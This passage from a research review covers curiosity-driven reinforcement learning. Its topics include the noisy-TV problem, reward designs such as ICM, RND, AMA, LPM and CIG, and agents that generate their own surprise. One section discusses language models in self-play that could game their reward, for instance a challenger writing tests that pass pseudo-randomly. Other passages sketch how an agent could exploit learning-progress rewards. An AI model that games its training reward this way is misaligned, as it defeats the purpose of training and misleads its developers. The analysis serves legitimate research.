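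In practice they used the squared error, which has the same problem. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 every time. They add that a poor learning algorithm, an overly simple model or hidden information can make events just as unpredictable for the agent, even if the world is not random.

They had not seen this problem in their experiments on games, so they designed a 3D maze of nine rooms to produce it. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received an outside reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents with only this reward never found the goal. With curiosity added, they typically learned to reach it every time.

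Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched to a random channel. They tested the forward model with inverse-dynamics features, which come from an encoder trained as in ICM, and with random features, which come from an encoder with fixed random weights. The random-features method differs from RND, despite the similar name, because its forward model has to predict the next image's features before that image appears. They had also tried raw pixels, which worked badly in games, and features from an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images), which were somewhat unstable.

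The published learning curves show the average outside reward during training, with and without the television. The television "drastically slows down learning" with both sets of features, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training.

This result fits the entropy argument, but the curves do not show how long the agents watched the television or how often they changed the channel. Some of the delay may have had other causes. The extra action gave the agent one more way to waste a step. Burda and colleagues also divided the curiosity reward by a running estimate of how much it varied, so large errors at the television could have reduced the reward for exploring elsewhere. A television that showed its channels in a fixed order would have helped separate these effects.

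*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) cites the experiment as a case of an agent drawn to the television instead of looking for its goal. This interpretation is reasonable, but the curves directly show only that the agent took longer to learn to reach the goal. The paper also describes an ICM agent that kept firing its weapon in a maze without a television.

### Why the remote control matters

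In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) distinguish a television that is already on from one that the agent turns on with a remote control. The first kind can fill part of every image, like the white noise in the test of ICM, or stay in one place.

Noise that is always present adds about the same reward everywhere, so it does not draw the agent to any particular place, but it can still make the useful part of the reward hard to detect. Noise tied to a place can attract the agent, because the reward is higher there. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), for example, uses a grid world of 30 by 30 squares in which the right half shows random pixels. One version of RND receives the agent's position and another receives the pixels. The first has only 900 positions to learn, so the noise cannot affect its reward. The second may keep receiving new images for as long as the agent stays on the right.

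In principle, ICM can ignore noise that is always present or tied to a place, because the random pixels do not reveal which action the agent took. But with action-triggered noise, such as a picture that changes only when the agent presses a button, the inverse model can recognise the button press by comparing the pictures before and after the step.

The encoder processes one observation at a time, so it cannot record that the picture has changed. It must record something about each picture for the inverse model to compare. Suppose it sorts the pictures into k equally common groups. Two random pictures in a row fall into different groups with probability 1 − 1/k, and the forward model is surprised by log₂ k bits when it learns the new picture's group:

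| Groups the encoder distinguishes | Button presses that visibly change the group | Surprise per press |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignores the screen) | 0% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 16 | 94% | 4 bits |
| 256 | 99.6% | 8 bits |

The more the encoder helps the inverse model recognise button presses, the more unpredictable the features become, so ICM rewards the agent for pressing the button. ICM correctly treats the screen as something the agent can affect, because the agent does control whether the picture changes. But ICM's design also wrongly assumes that the agent can learn to predict whatever it can affect.

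Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this kind of noise in several games. In a grid world with four or six rooms, an action called "done" replaced about half of the next observation with random values and had no other effect. The action greatly reduced the number of states visited by an agent rewarded for raw prediction error. This agent had no filter, so the result is not evidence about ICM.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested agents in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, adding an action that replaced the next frame with pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images. The agents received only curiosity rewards during training, and the researchers used the game's score to measure how well they explored. Without the new action, ICM and RND both did better than raw-pixel curiosity, but both were vulnerable to the noise when the action was available. The researchers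 suggest that RND remains vulnerable when the trap contains many new states.

The argument about groups of pictures does not fully explain ICM's failure in these games. A single feature that distinguished CIFAR-10 pictures from game frames would be enough to identify the new action, and the forward model could predict that feature perfectly. The encoder therefore did not need to encode anything else about the pictures, but it may have done so anyway because the inverse model's training does not penalise unnecessary detail.

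The same weakness has appeared in newer kinds of agents. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) added ICM, RND and several other rewards to DreamerV2, an agent that learns a model of its world and practises on imagined sequences of about 15 steps. They trained the agents without outside reward on three grid-world tasks, each with and without random distractors that depended on the agent's actions. With the distractors, agents using ICM or RND dropped to almost no successes, while those using rewards based on an ensemble of predictors kept succeeding throughout training.

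### A noisy room on the way to a goal

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much time agents spent near the noise. The agent started in the top-left corner of a four-room maze and had to reach the bottom-right corner. An extra coordinate in its observation took a random value between 0 and 11 at every step in the bottom-left room and was always 0 in the other rooms. The agent could influence this value only by entering or leaving the bottom-left room.

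One agent combined RND with an outside reward for reaching the goal, weighted twice as heavily. The other, called SGCRL, received a description of the goal but no reward. It learns similar representations for states that are likely to follow one another, then heads for states whose representations are similar to the goal's. The representations of states on unsuccessful routes gradually become less similar to the goal's, so the agent tries somewhere else.

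| | RND agent | SGCRL agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without noise | 90% | 98% |
| Fall in success rate with noise | About 11% | About 8% |
| Cells visited without noise | 82% of 121 | 90% of 121 |
| Cells visited with noise | 91% of 371 | 36% of 371 |

The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as SGCRL did, even after it had found the goal. Yet the noise reduced the RND agent's success rate only slightly more than SGCRL's. An agent can waste many steps and still reach the goal before time runs out, so comparing success rates alone would have missed most of the difference.

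Coverage, the share of cells that an agent visits, is normally a sign of good exploration, but here it partly measures distraction. The random coordinate added 250 cells, all in the noisy room, and an agent could visit them by waiting there while the coordinate changed. The RND agent visited about 338 cells. At most 121 of these were ordinary cells, so at least about 217 existed only because of the noise.

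The time spent in the noisy room is the most direct evidence that noise attracts an RND agent, but the comparison is with SGCRL, a very different agent that heads for a goal, while RND rewards wandering even where there is no noise. The agents could also reach the goal through either the noisy room or the top-right room, so some of the difference may come from a preference for one route. Comparing the RND agent's time in the same room with and without noise would avoid both problems.

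### Whether the agents choose the screen

These experiments do not clearly show an agent learning what a screen does and then choosing it for that reason. Burda and colleagues measured success at the task, Mavor-Parker and colleagues measured states visited and game scores, and Joseph and colleagues counted completed episodes. All of these can fall when an agent watches a screen, but also when noise makes learning harder. Bastankhah and colleagues did measure time, but their agent had no button to press.

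Burda and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, an algorithm that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. An agent could therefore learn to press the button without predicting that this will produce a random picture. ICM's forward model does predict the consequences of actions, but the agent uses it only to calculate the reward, not to plan. The DreamerV2 agents come closer to choosing with foresight, because they practise in a learned model of the world.

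A better test would first let an agent learn how the remote control works, then move the television to an unfamiliar part of the maze. If the agent went out of its way to reach the television, and did so less often when the channels came in a predictable order, this would be good evidence that it was seeking the random pictures.

### How the screen differs from a delusion box

A television with a remote control gives the agent much less power than a delusion box does. The agent can choose when the picture changes but not which picture appears, and it can look away. It also can't use the television to fake reaching a goal, as it could with the box.

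The agent's observations of the television are also accurate, since the television really is showing those pictures. An agent that watches it all day neglects the rest of the world but has not falsified its own observations.

The CIFAR-10 action is closer to a delusion box because it replaces the whole frame. An agent that took this action at every step would see nothing of the game, like an agent that had set its delusion box to show random pictures. But an agent using the CIFAR-10 action could not choose the pictures, and the game would reappear as soon as it took a different action.

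These experiments therefore bear on only one prediction about delusion boxes, that an entropy-seeking agent would choose a box with random output. They do not test whether a reward-seeking agent would fake its reward or whether a prediction-seeking agent would show itself the same picture forever. Even for an agent that seeks prediction errors, a television that chooses its channels at random differs from a deterministic box program, because a good enough forward model could eventually learn to predict only the program's output.

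## Sources of surprise that trained agents found unprompted

In most noisy-TV experiments, researchers put a source of noise in front of the agent. Some curious agents have instead found or made their own sources of surprise, using only the ordinary actions of a game or simulator.

### Firing in a maze

The clearest case comes from *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, in which Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues trained agents in DMLab, a simulator of 3D mazes. Each episode lasted two minutes and had a new random layout and wall textures. The agent had DMLab's standard set of nine actions, eight for moving or turning and one for firing a weapon. The researchers did not look for a set that would cause trouble.

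The researchers compared agents that all learned with PPO but had different curiosity rewards. One agent had no curiosity reward. Another had the ICM reward, which is given for errors in predicting the features of the next image. A third had the researchers' own reward, which is given for observations many steps away from those in the agent's memory. They trained each agent with 30 random seeds.

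On levels where the goal was hard to reach, the ICM agent learned to "entertain itself by firing until it runs out of ammunition". It still did slightly better than the agent without curiosity, averaging 11.2 points per episode compared with 8.6 when the goal was never in the starting room.

Savinov and colleagues then removed the outside reward and measured how much of the maze each agent covered. They also repeated the test without the firing action:

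| Curiosity reward | Coverage score with firing | Coverage score without firing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 217 |
| ICM | 72 | 87 |
| Savinov and colleagues' reward | 475 | 492 |

The agent without curiosity now had no reward, so its score of 191 probably reflects more or less random movement. The ICM agent covered only 38% as much. Its coverage rose early in training and then fell, which suggests that it first learned to explore and later to stay put.

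Firing explains little of this, since the ICM agent without the weapon still covered only 40% as much as the agent with no curiosity. After watching videos, the researchers hypothesized that it got stuck near walls with varied textures. An agent's view changes most when it moves close to a wall, so its prediction errors should be largest there. Repeating the experiment with plain walls would test this hypothesis.

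A fault in the researchers' version of ICM is an unlikely explanation, because the same version learned to reach the goal every time in a fixed maze in another simulator. There the agent had only three actions and could not fire.

ICM's filter does not remove the effects of firing, for the same reason it fails with a remote control. But the effects of a shot and the appearance of a wall need not be random. An agent that had learned a wall's texture could predict how the wall would look after a turn. In DMLab the textures change every episode, so the agent keeps seeing walls its model has not learned. Schmidhuber's 1991 warning about things a model can learn only very slowly may therefore fit this case better than his warning about noise.

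### Room boundaries, skulls and laser gates

The agent that moved back and forth between two rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* also found its own source of surprise. The game's random repeats of its actions were a standard precaution against agents that memorise a sequence of moves, not a trap for curious ones. The agent finished training with an average score of 400, compared with 8,152 for the RND agent, and Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*

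"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" describes a different behavior in the RND agent under the heading "Dancing with skulls". Once the agent had collected all the outside reward it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges.

Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience, so the predictor has had little training on them. A plot of one episode supports this, as the RND reward peaked when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or got past an obstacle. Dying also carried little penalty, because the agent's curiosity reward continued after a game over and it lost only the time it needed to get back.

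Jumping over the skull may have stayed rewarding because the many combinations of the skull's position and the agent's kept producing slightly new images. Rarity alone cannot explain the behavior, because each jump gives the predictor another example and should make the next jump less rewarding.

Unlike the ICM agent in the maze, this agent did not stop exploring early. The best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. To finish the level, it had to save keys for two locked doors instead of using them sooner for an immediate reward, and it rarely did. It may have turned to the skulls because it had not learned how to reach any more new places.

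### Juggling and long rallies

An agent can also make its world less predictable in ways that look like skill. In the *Large-Scale Study*, Burda and colleagues gave a curious agent one paddle and two balls in a physics simulator, with no outside reward. The agent learned to intercept and hit the balls. The researchers described this as juggling-like behaviour and tracked it by counting bounces.

Curious agents also played both sides of the video game *Pong*, again without a score. The two players shared part of their network and learned to keep the ball in play for longer and longer. Eventually the rallies lasted more steps than the game's emulator could handle. The background began to change colour at random, and the game stopped responding to the agents' actions.

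The agents' long rallies had a side effect much like a noisy TV, which was the appearance of the colours. The agents' learned behaviour collapsed when the colours appeared, and nothing suggests that the agents had been trying to produce them.

The rallies have at least two possible explanations. A ball in play may be harder to predict than a ball about to be served, or the agents may have been avoiding a return to the familiar start of the game. In other games, the researchers saw agents avoid dying because death sent them back to the familiar start. In *Breakout*, where a player knocks out bricks with a ball, both motives favour good play, because each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks and losing the last life restores the familiar wall.

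Game designers are therefore partly responsible for these skills. Curious agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than random agents in 75% of the Atari games tested. In some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent could score lower than a random one.

### Agents that played with objects

In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) tried to reproduce the way infants play. Their simulated agent moved around a 10-by-10-metre room and could push or twist nearby objects. Its world model used the images before and after each action to infer which action the agent had taken. A second network, the self-model, predicted how large the world model's errors would be after each possible action, and the agent favoured actions with large predicted errors.

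The agent first learned the effects of its own movements, and its errors fell. Then it turned to the objects, which were harder to predict, and its errors rose again. With two objects in the room, an agent that predicted its errors 40 steps ahead learned to bring the objects together and play with both, but one that looked only five steps ahead did not.

This reward could also have led to useless behaviour. If the agent presses an object straight into the floor, the object does not move however hard the agent pushes. The images then contain no information about the force, so the world model keeps making errors. An agent that did this constantly would count as interacting with an object in every frame.

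Haber and colleagues therefore tested what the agents had learned, using new data that they collected with random actions. They compared the curious agent with one that acted randomly and with a curious agent whose image encoder kept its random initial weights:

| | Random actions | Curious, fixed encoder | Curious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with an object in view and within reach | 0.4% | 47.9% | 61.1% |
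| Accuracy in identifying the force applied to an object | 42.1% | 33.1% | 51.1% |
| Accuracy in recognising which of 16 objects was in view | 12.3% | 22.0% | 28.5% |

The curious agent learned more about objects than the random one. Training with two objects raised its recognition accuracy further, to 39.7% for the version that looked 40 steps ahead. The agent in the middle column spent nearly half its time near objects but identified forces less accurately than an agent that had hardly touched them. Its fixed encoder limited what it could learn, and the tests were necessary because an observer could not have guessed this from its behaviour.

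Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, followed curious agents for longer. They rewarded a simulated robot arm only for prediction errors and gave it two cubes. In one run of 100,000 episodes, it first pushed the cubes around, then learned to lift one reliably. Later it carried cubes out of its workspace, balanced them on edges and corners, and finally moved both at once. A simulated humanoid learned to balance on one foot, sit down and leap backwards.

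These agents kept moving on to new behaviour, but they also lost much of what they had learned. The arm stopped its sustained lifting after about 35,000 episodes because lifting no longer brought enough reward. Groth and colleagues had saved copies of the agent during training, and copies from the right period helped a new agent learn to lift the cube about as quickly as a hand-designed series of training rewards did. They also note that another team's curious agents ended up making extreme spinning motions, which theirs did not.

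### Telling play from self-generated surprise

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes the move from prediction error to learning progress as a shift from "what surprises the agent" to "what the agent is coming to understand". An observer can look for the same difference by checking whether the agent's predictions improve, its skills transfer to other tasks, and it keeps exploring.

Improvement is the most direct evidence if researchers measure it on situations the agent did not create. Otherwise, an agent could pass the test by getting better at predicting something it made itself. Haber and colleagues' agent passes this test, while Yudkowsky's encryption device would fail it. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes rewards that measure improvement during training, for example by comparing the current model's error with that of a slowly updated copy.

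Transfer shows that a skill is useful, but not that the agent can predict the skill's results. A robot that can hit a ball may be useful even if it never learns to predict where the ball will go. In *Super Mario Bros.*, Burda and colleagues found that curiosity training on one level helped an agent explore the next. On a later level with night-time colours, this training helped only agents with inverse-dynamics features.

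A fall in exploration is a warning sign, as it was for the ICM agent in the maze, but an agent may also stop exploring because it has nothing left to learn. Coverage is a poor measure for a robot arm that stays at one table and keeps finding new things to do with two cubes.

By these standards, Haber and colleagues' agent was playing usefully, and so was the robot arm while it learned to lift. The ICM agent's firing looks like self-generated surprise, although a direct test of its predictions would strengthen the case. The juggling and the *Pong* rallies are unclear cases, because the number of bounces and the length of a rally do not show whether the agents were still learning.

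### Language models that set their own tasks

Since 2025, a similar problem has come up for language models that write their own training tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model writes programming tasks and tries to solve them. For each task, its reward is 1 minus the share of its attempts that succeed, or zero if they all succeed or all fail. If the task were to predict the output of a program that simulates a coin toss, a model guessing at random would therefore get a reward of about 0.5 each time without learning anything.

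The designers excluded programs with random output by running each program twice, rejecting it if the outputs differed, and barring Python's `random` module. They said they did this to keep the answers simple to check. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the model would have learned to write such programs.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a capable enough model could get around such rules. In its setup, a challenger introduces bugs into software and a solver tries to fix them. The challenger gets the most reward when the solver succeeds about 20% of the time. A challenger that could change the tests could write one that passed at random 20% of the time. If the rules forbade randomness, the test could calculate its result from the exact text of the solver's code, using a function whose output looks random but is always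 the same for the same text.

The solver would learn nothing, for much the same reason that the encryption device defeats a limited compressor. The argument is theoretical, and the paper adds that even a superintelligent challenger might not find the strategy if it did not understand its own situation.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) discusses R-Zero, which rewards one model for writing questions that a second model answers inconsistently. Training treats the second model's most common answer as correct. Over three rounds, the accuracy of these answers fell from 79% to 63%, and performance then got worse. The first model may have drifted towards writing confusing questions, but questions that were merely harder would also have made the answers less accurate.

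*CDE* (2025) gives a language model a bonus for writing sentences to which it assigns low probability. The model could earn this bonus by writing nonsense, so the method limits the bonus to a fraction of the reward for the answer.

Four arXiv searches for work from 2024 to 2026 found no curious agent that had built a lasting source of novelty or altered its own sensors. The searches did not include sensor tampering by name or cover news or the wider web, so they could easily have missed a case. Among the older experiments, Haber and colleagues' agent came closest to building something when it pushed two objects together, but it could not alter its own camera images. They left the construction of "useful environmental structures" to future work.

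## Tests of rewards designed to ignore noise

KL-KSA calculates information gain exactly, but agents that learn from camera images cannot, so designers have looked for rewards that take less computation. These rewards are meant to stay high while an agent has something to learn and fall to zero when only irreducible uncertainty remains. Agents trained with them usually cope better with a noisy TV than agents rewarded for prediction error. But each reward only approximates information gain, and an agent could exploit the difference.

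### Distance from memory and better forecasts

Savinov and colleagues, who also trained the ICM agent that fired its weapon at nothing, designed a reward based on reachability. They trained a network to predict whether an agent could get from one observation to another within a few steps. The agent keeps a memory of observations from the current episode and receives a bonus only when a new observation is more than a few steps from all of them. If the agent changes the channel on a television, the new picture is one step from the old one, so with an accurate network the agent would receive no bonus, however surprising the picture.

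The network can have difficulty because it has to assess pictures it has never seen. Hou and colleagues tested EDT, a later reward that also measures distance in steps, on pairs of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 was always followed by the same picture, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. EDT gave the random pairs a higher reward throughout training. Hou and colleagues explain that such rewards need a varied memory before they can detect noise, and early in training almost every random picture looks new.

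In *World Discovery Models*, Azar, Piot and colleagues (2019) proposed a reward called NDIGO. The agent forecasts a future observation before and after seeing the current one, and its reward is the reduction in error. Seeing an object in a room improves the forecast because the object will probably still be there later, but seeing static earns nothing because it does not help the agent forecast the static five steps later. In small navigation tasks, agents with other rewards followed the noise, while the NDIGO agent learned more about the rest of its world.

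NDIGO has the same weakness as a reward for information gain about the order of a shuffled deck. Suppose a television shows the same random picture until the agent presses a button on the remote control. Each new picture helps the agent forecast the next few steps, so the agent can keep earning rewards by pressing the button, looking for a while and pressing again.

### Subtracting the estimated noise

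Mavor-Parker and colleagues kept the prediction-error reward but subtracted an estimate of the noise. Their aleatoric mapping agent, or AMA, has a network that predicts both the value of each pixel and the variance v of that value. The reward, averaged over pixels, is

r = (prediction error)² − ηv

where η sets the weight of the subtraction. Nobody tells the network how noisy a pixel is. It learns v by minimising

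e/(2v) + (λ/2) ln v

where e is the squared error and λ is a constant. A large v makes the first term small but the second term large. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = e/λ, so with λ = 1 the network learns to predict the size of its own average error.

On the digit task, a network trained only to reduce squared error kept giving a much higher reward for the random pairs, while AMA eventually gave the same reward for both kinds of pairs. In the grid world where the "done" action scrambled half the next observation, the noise hardly affected the number of states AMA visited. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, AMA did better than raw-pixel curiosity, ICM and RND when an action could bring up random pictures, although ICM and RND did better without that action.

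The settings in these two games suggest that AMA was avoiding noise rather than ignoring it. With λ = 1 and η = 2, a pixel that is black or white at random has an error of 0.25 and, after training, an estimated variance of 0.25. Watching it gives the agent an average reward of 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 = −0.25. An agent with these settings might also avoid a place that is noisy but worth exploring.

Another problem is that the variance estimate, v, tracks all remaining error, whatever its cause. If the network is slow to learn a complicated but predictable pattern, the agent may subtract that error as if it were noise, and the reward will disappear before the agent has learned the pattern. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may not remove exactly the irreducible error, and that the variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where a curious agent spends much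 of its time.

They also found a natural source of noise in the Atari game *Bank Heist*, where a getaway car robs banks in a maze and the banks move to random positions whenever the car leaves the maze and returns. An ICM agent learned to leave and re-enter the maze repeatedly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also couldn't predict. Its score rose because banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, but it covered less of the maze. When they added noise subtraction to ICM, the agent covered more of the maze but scored fewer points, so score was a misleading measure of exploration in this game.

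### A memory for surprises

Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surprise*, reward an agent for new kinds of surprise. They define a surprise as the full list of differences between prediction and observation, rather than the size of the error. An autoencoder reconstructs each surprise using a memory of earlier surprises in the episode, and the reward is the reconstruction error. White noise causes large surprises, but the autoencoder can learn to copy them from input to output, and then the reward for them is small.

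In one test, agents had to find a red box in a 3D maze and could at any time take an action that showed a white-noise image. Adding the surprise memory to RND raised the average return by about 25%, to 0.9. An agent with no curiosity reward got 0.85, which was better than RND alone and only slightly worse than RND with the surprise memory. That last difference is small for an experiment with five runs.

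The surprise memory does not measure learning. If the autoencoder learned to copy everything well, it would remove the reward for useful surprises as well as for noise. If a noise source kept changing the pattern of the agent's errors, each new pattern could earn a reward until the autoencoder learned to copy it.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues returned to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding learning progress. They define the noisy-TV problem by writing the next observation as

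o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

where g(s′, a) is what the agent would observe without noise after action a leads to state s′, and ε is random noise that has nothing to do with how the environment works. As ε grows, it dominates any reward based on prediction error or novelty. The definition assumes that the noise has no structure an agent could learn, which leaves out sources that are only partly random.

Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and an error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

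r = (expected log error before the update) − (log error now)

where the error is the mean squared error over all pixels. If an update reduces the error from 0.04 to 0.02, the reward is ln 0.04 − ln 0.02 = 0.69. For static that is black or white at random, the error is about 0.25 both before and after the update, so the average reward is zero.

Because of the logarithm, halving the error always earns a reward of 0.69, even if the error was tiny. In principle, an agent could stay in an almost perfectly predictable room and collect rewards as its error fell from one millionth to half a millionth. This did not happen on the digit task, where the rewards for the predictable and the random pairs both reached zero after about 150 training steps. AMA's rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero, and for part of that time AMA gave the random pairs higher rewards.

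Hou and colleagues also prove a connection with information gain. Under their assumptions,

r ≥ IG/c

where IG is the information gained about the model's parameters and c is a positive constant. They also prove that the reward is zero if the agent gains no information, and that the converse holds under a further condition. They describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, but the inequality shows only that a large information gain guarantees a large reward. It does not rule out a large reward for a small gain, which is what an agent would look for if it were exploiting the reward.

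The proof also concerns a somewhat different quantity from the one the agent computes. The proof averages the earlier error over all the parameter values the agent considered possible, while LPM's error model learns from the recorded errors of a single network. The proof also assumes independent Gaussian noise. Hou and colleagues say the effect of dropping this assumption is hard to analyse, and they rely on experiments instead.

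Agents explored a 3D maze with 2,176 states without outside reward. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random CIFAR-10 picture. LPM visited the most states in both noisy versions, averaging 1,434 and 1,340. Without noise, EDT visited the most, with 1,276, and LPM visited about 1,269, as inferred from its overall average. Noise should not help an agent that ignores it, so LPM's higher scores with noise suggest that results vary a lot between runs or that the noise affected the agent in some other way.

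The method was also tested on a car in a valley, with an extra control that froze the car and replaced its position and speed with random numbers. The table shows the percentage of position and speed combinations visited by six of the seven methods, averaged over five runs:

| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 | 12% |
| Disagreement among predictors | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 | 33% |
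| EDT | 82.2 ± 13.6 | 53.5 ± 10.5 | 35% |
| RND | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 | 38% |
| AMA | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 | 60% |
| ICM | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 | 86% |

LPM lost the least, but without noise it scored below three of the other methods. With noise, its 6-point lead over disagreement is uncertain, because if the ± figures are standard deviations, the difference is smaller than its standard error. AMA fell sharply here but succeeded in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' experiments, so its resistance to noise may depend on the task or the settings.

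These falls reflect more than attraction to noise. The car froze whenever the extra control was above zero, so even an agent with no interest in noise would have wasted many steps before learning to keep that control below zero.

LPM was tested in three Atari games, each with and without random pictures, and got the highest score in four of the six cases. With the pictures available, its score was 3.9% lower in *Space Invaders*, 4.7% lower in *Up'n Down* and 0.3% higher in *Ms. Pac-Man*.

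### How an agent could exploit learning progress

LPM subtracts reward when predictions get worse, which gives it some protection against forgetting and relearning. Suppose the model's error on a puzzle falls from 0.5 to 0.05. If the agent looks once per update, it earns ln 10 = 2.3 in total. The agent then leaves, and the model forgets the puzzle. The error model still predicts an error of 0.05 when the agent returns, so the agent loses 2.3 on its first look and earns nothing over the whole cycle.

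This protection fails if the error model also forgets. It learns from a short queue, which held the latest 100 errors in the maze and 128 in the Atari games. If the error model predicts an error of 0.5 when the agent returns, the agent loses nothing and can earn the 2.3 again. The dynamics model learns from a separate store of past experience, so how much it forgets depends on how much that store holds.

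A noise source whose statistics keep changing might offer an easier way to exploit the reward. For example, static could switch between dark and bright when the agent presses a button, so that the model has to relearn the average brightness after each switch. If the agent loses 2.3 units of reward for each look before the model's next update and gains 2.3 for each look after it, then 10 looks before the update and 50 after it give a net gain of 40 × 2.3 = 92. This assumes that ten looks are enough for the model to adjust, and that the error model does not learn to predict the pattern.

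Hou and colleagues did not test either possibility. Their noise always came from the same distribution, so the model had nothing to relearn.

### Disagreement and Conditional Information Gain

Another approach is to train several predictors and reward the agent when they disagree. The agent Plan2Explore has five networks that predict the next state of its learned world model, and its reward is the variance of their predictions. Suppose a pixel is black (0) or white (1) at random. Training drives all five networks towards a prediction of 0.5, so the reward falls to zero, although their squared error stays at 0.25. For a pixel in an unfamiliar room, the networks might predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives a variance of 0.08.

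Joseph and colleagues describe such rewards as immune to noise by construction, which is true once the networks have learned the same average. Other tests found that disagreement was less reliable before then. In Le and colleagues' maze, an agent rewarded for disagreement did worse than one with no curiosity, and in the valley its coverage fell by a third. This may be because an agent watching random pictures makes each prediction from a picture it has never seen, so its networks' predictions may differ.

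The networks' predictions can also agree because they are all wrong in the same way. Joseph and colleagues trained all five networks on the same data and varied only their initial weights, so the agent might neglect a place where this happened.

Their own reward, Conditional Information Gain (CIG), corrects a different fault in Plan2Explore. If a planned route passes the same unfamiliar junction five times, Plan2Explore counts the full disagreement each time, although the first visit might teach the agent most of what it could learn there. CIG starts from the information that a whole planned route would provide about the model's parameters w:

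I(w; s₁, …, s_T | D) = Σ I(w; s_t | s₁, …, s_t₋₁, D)

Here D is the agent's past experience and s_t is the state at step t of the plan. The formula counts only what each step would add beyond that experience and the earlier steps of the plan.

Calculating this exactly would require a probability distribution over all possible parameters, so Joseph and colleagues use the five networks instead. But finding out which of five equally likely networks is right provides at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information, and a single observation may be enough to identify it. There would then be almost no reward for the rest of the plan.

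They solve this by summarising the disagreement at each pair of steps as a single number, which lets all 15 steps of a plan contribute. The reward becomes

r = ln(K + σ²d − R)

where K is the disagreement at the current step, R is the part of it that earlier steps already account for, σ² is the estimated noise, and d is the number of features. Suppose K = 4 and σ²d = 1. If the disagreement is unrelated to earlier steps, R = 0 and the reward is ln 5 = 1.61. If the step exactly repeats one earlier step, R = 4²/5 = 3.2 and the reward is only ln 1.8 = 0.59.

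Without this change, a simulated four-legged robot stopped finding new parts of its maze early in training. But the resulting formula is no longer an upper or lower bound on information gain. KL-KSA can never gain more information than it lacked at the start, whereas the CIG formula sets no such limit on the agent's total reward.

Forgetting is one way the total could keep growing. CIG keeps track of the earlier steps of a plan only until the plan ends, and everything else is retained only in the networks. If the networks forget a room, their predictions about it may disagree again, which would make the room rewarding again, and forgetting carries no penalty. The agent stored its latest million steps for training, but the robot's run lasted about 2.5 million, so data from a room it had not visited for a long time could be deleted.

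CIG uses the same noise estimate, σ², everywhere, which could also cause problems because a television is much noisier than a wall. Watching the television would raise the estimate and shrink the differences between rewards elsewhere. Joseph and colleagues rescale the rewards during training, which should offset some of this effect.

### Noise that the agent triggers but cannot choose

Joseph and colleagues designed their noise tests so that the agent controlled when the noise changed but not what it looked like. In two grid-world tasks, the "drop" action gave the floor new random colours. In a third, where the agent had to recognise a green goal on the floor, the action changed the colour of an orb instead. The action had no other effect, so the agent could repeat it to keep producing new colours.

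Among the ensemble methods, only CIG and Plan2Explore kept succeeding despite the noise, and CIG succeeded more often than Plan2Explore on all three tasks. On the hardest task without noise, an agent rewarded for visiting states unlike the others it visited had about twice as many successes as CIG. With noise, it had almost none and fell behind CIG.

The four-legged robot could change the colours of its maze walls by raising one of its controls above a threshold. CIG still covered nearly as much of the maze as before, while Plan2Explore covered less. In a button puzzle with 512 configurations, pressing the centre button changed the appearance of the robot arm. The noise reduced coverage less in this test, and even RND kept most of its coverage. One likely reason is that pressing the centre button was also a move in the puzzle, so an agent that pressed it to change the colours also changed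 the configuration.

For reasons that remain unexplained, an agent that multiplied Plan2Explore's reward by a bonus for novelty within the episode did better on the puzzle with noise than without it, and also outperformed CIG.

Over all 12 tasks, with and without noise, CIG had the best average score, and the estimated probability that it would beat any given rival on a randomly chosen task was at least 79%. The researchers measured successes and coverage but didn't count how often each agent triggered the noise. In the puzzle without noise, they counted button presses and found that the agent that sought unusual states pressed about ten times as often as CIG for similar coverage. Counting centre-button presses in the puzzle with noise would have shown whether agents pressed that button for the new colours.

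### Watching the screen as reward hacking

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, instead ask when a bonus can change what an agent finally learns to do, and they leave open how to measure learning. A BAMDP, or Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, describes a learning problem in which the agent's state includes everything it has observed. The agent can therefore improve its state by moving to a better place or by learning something useful.

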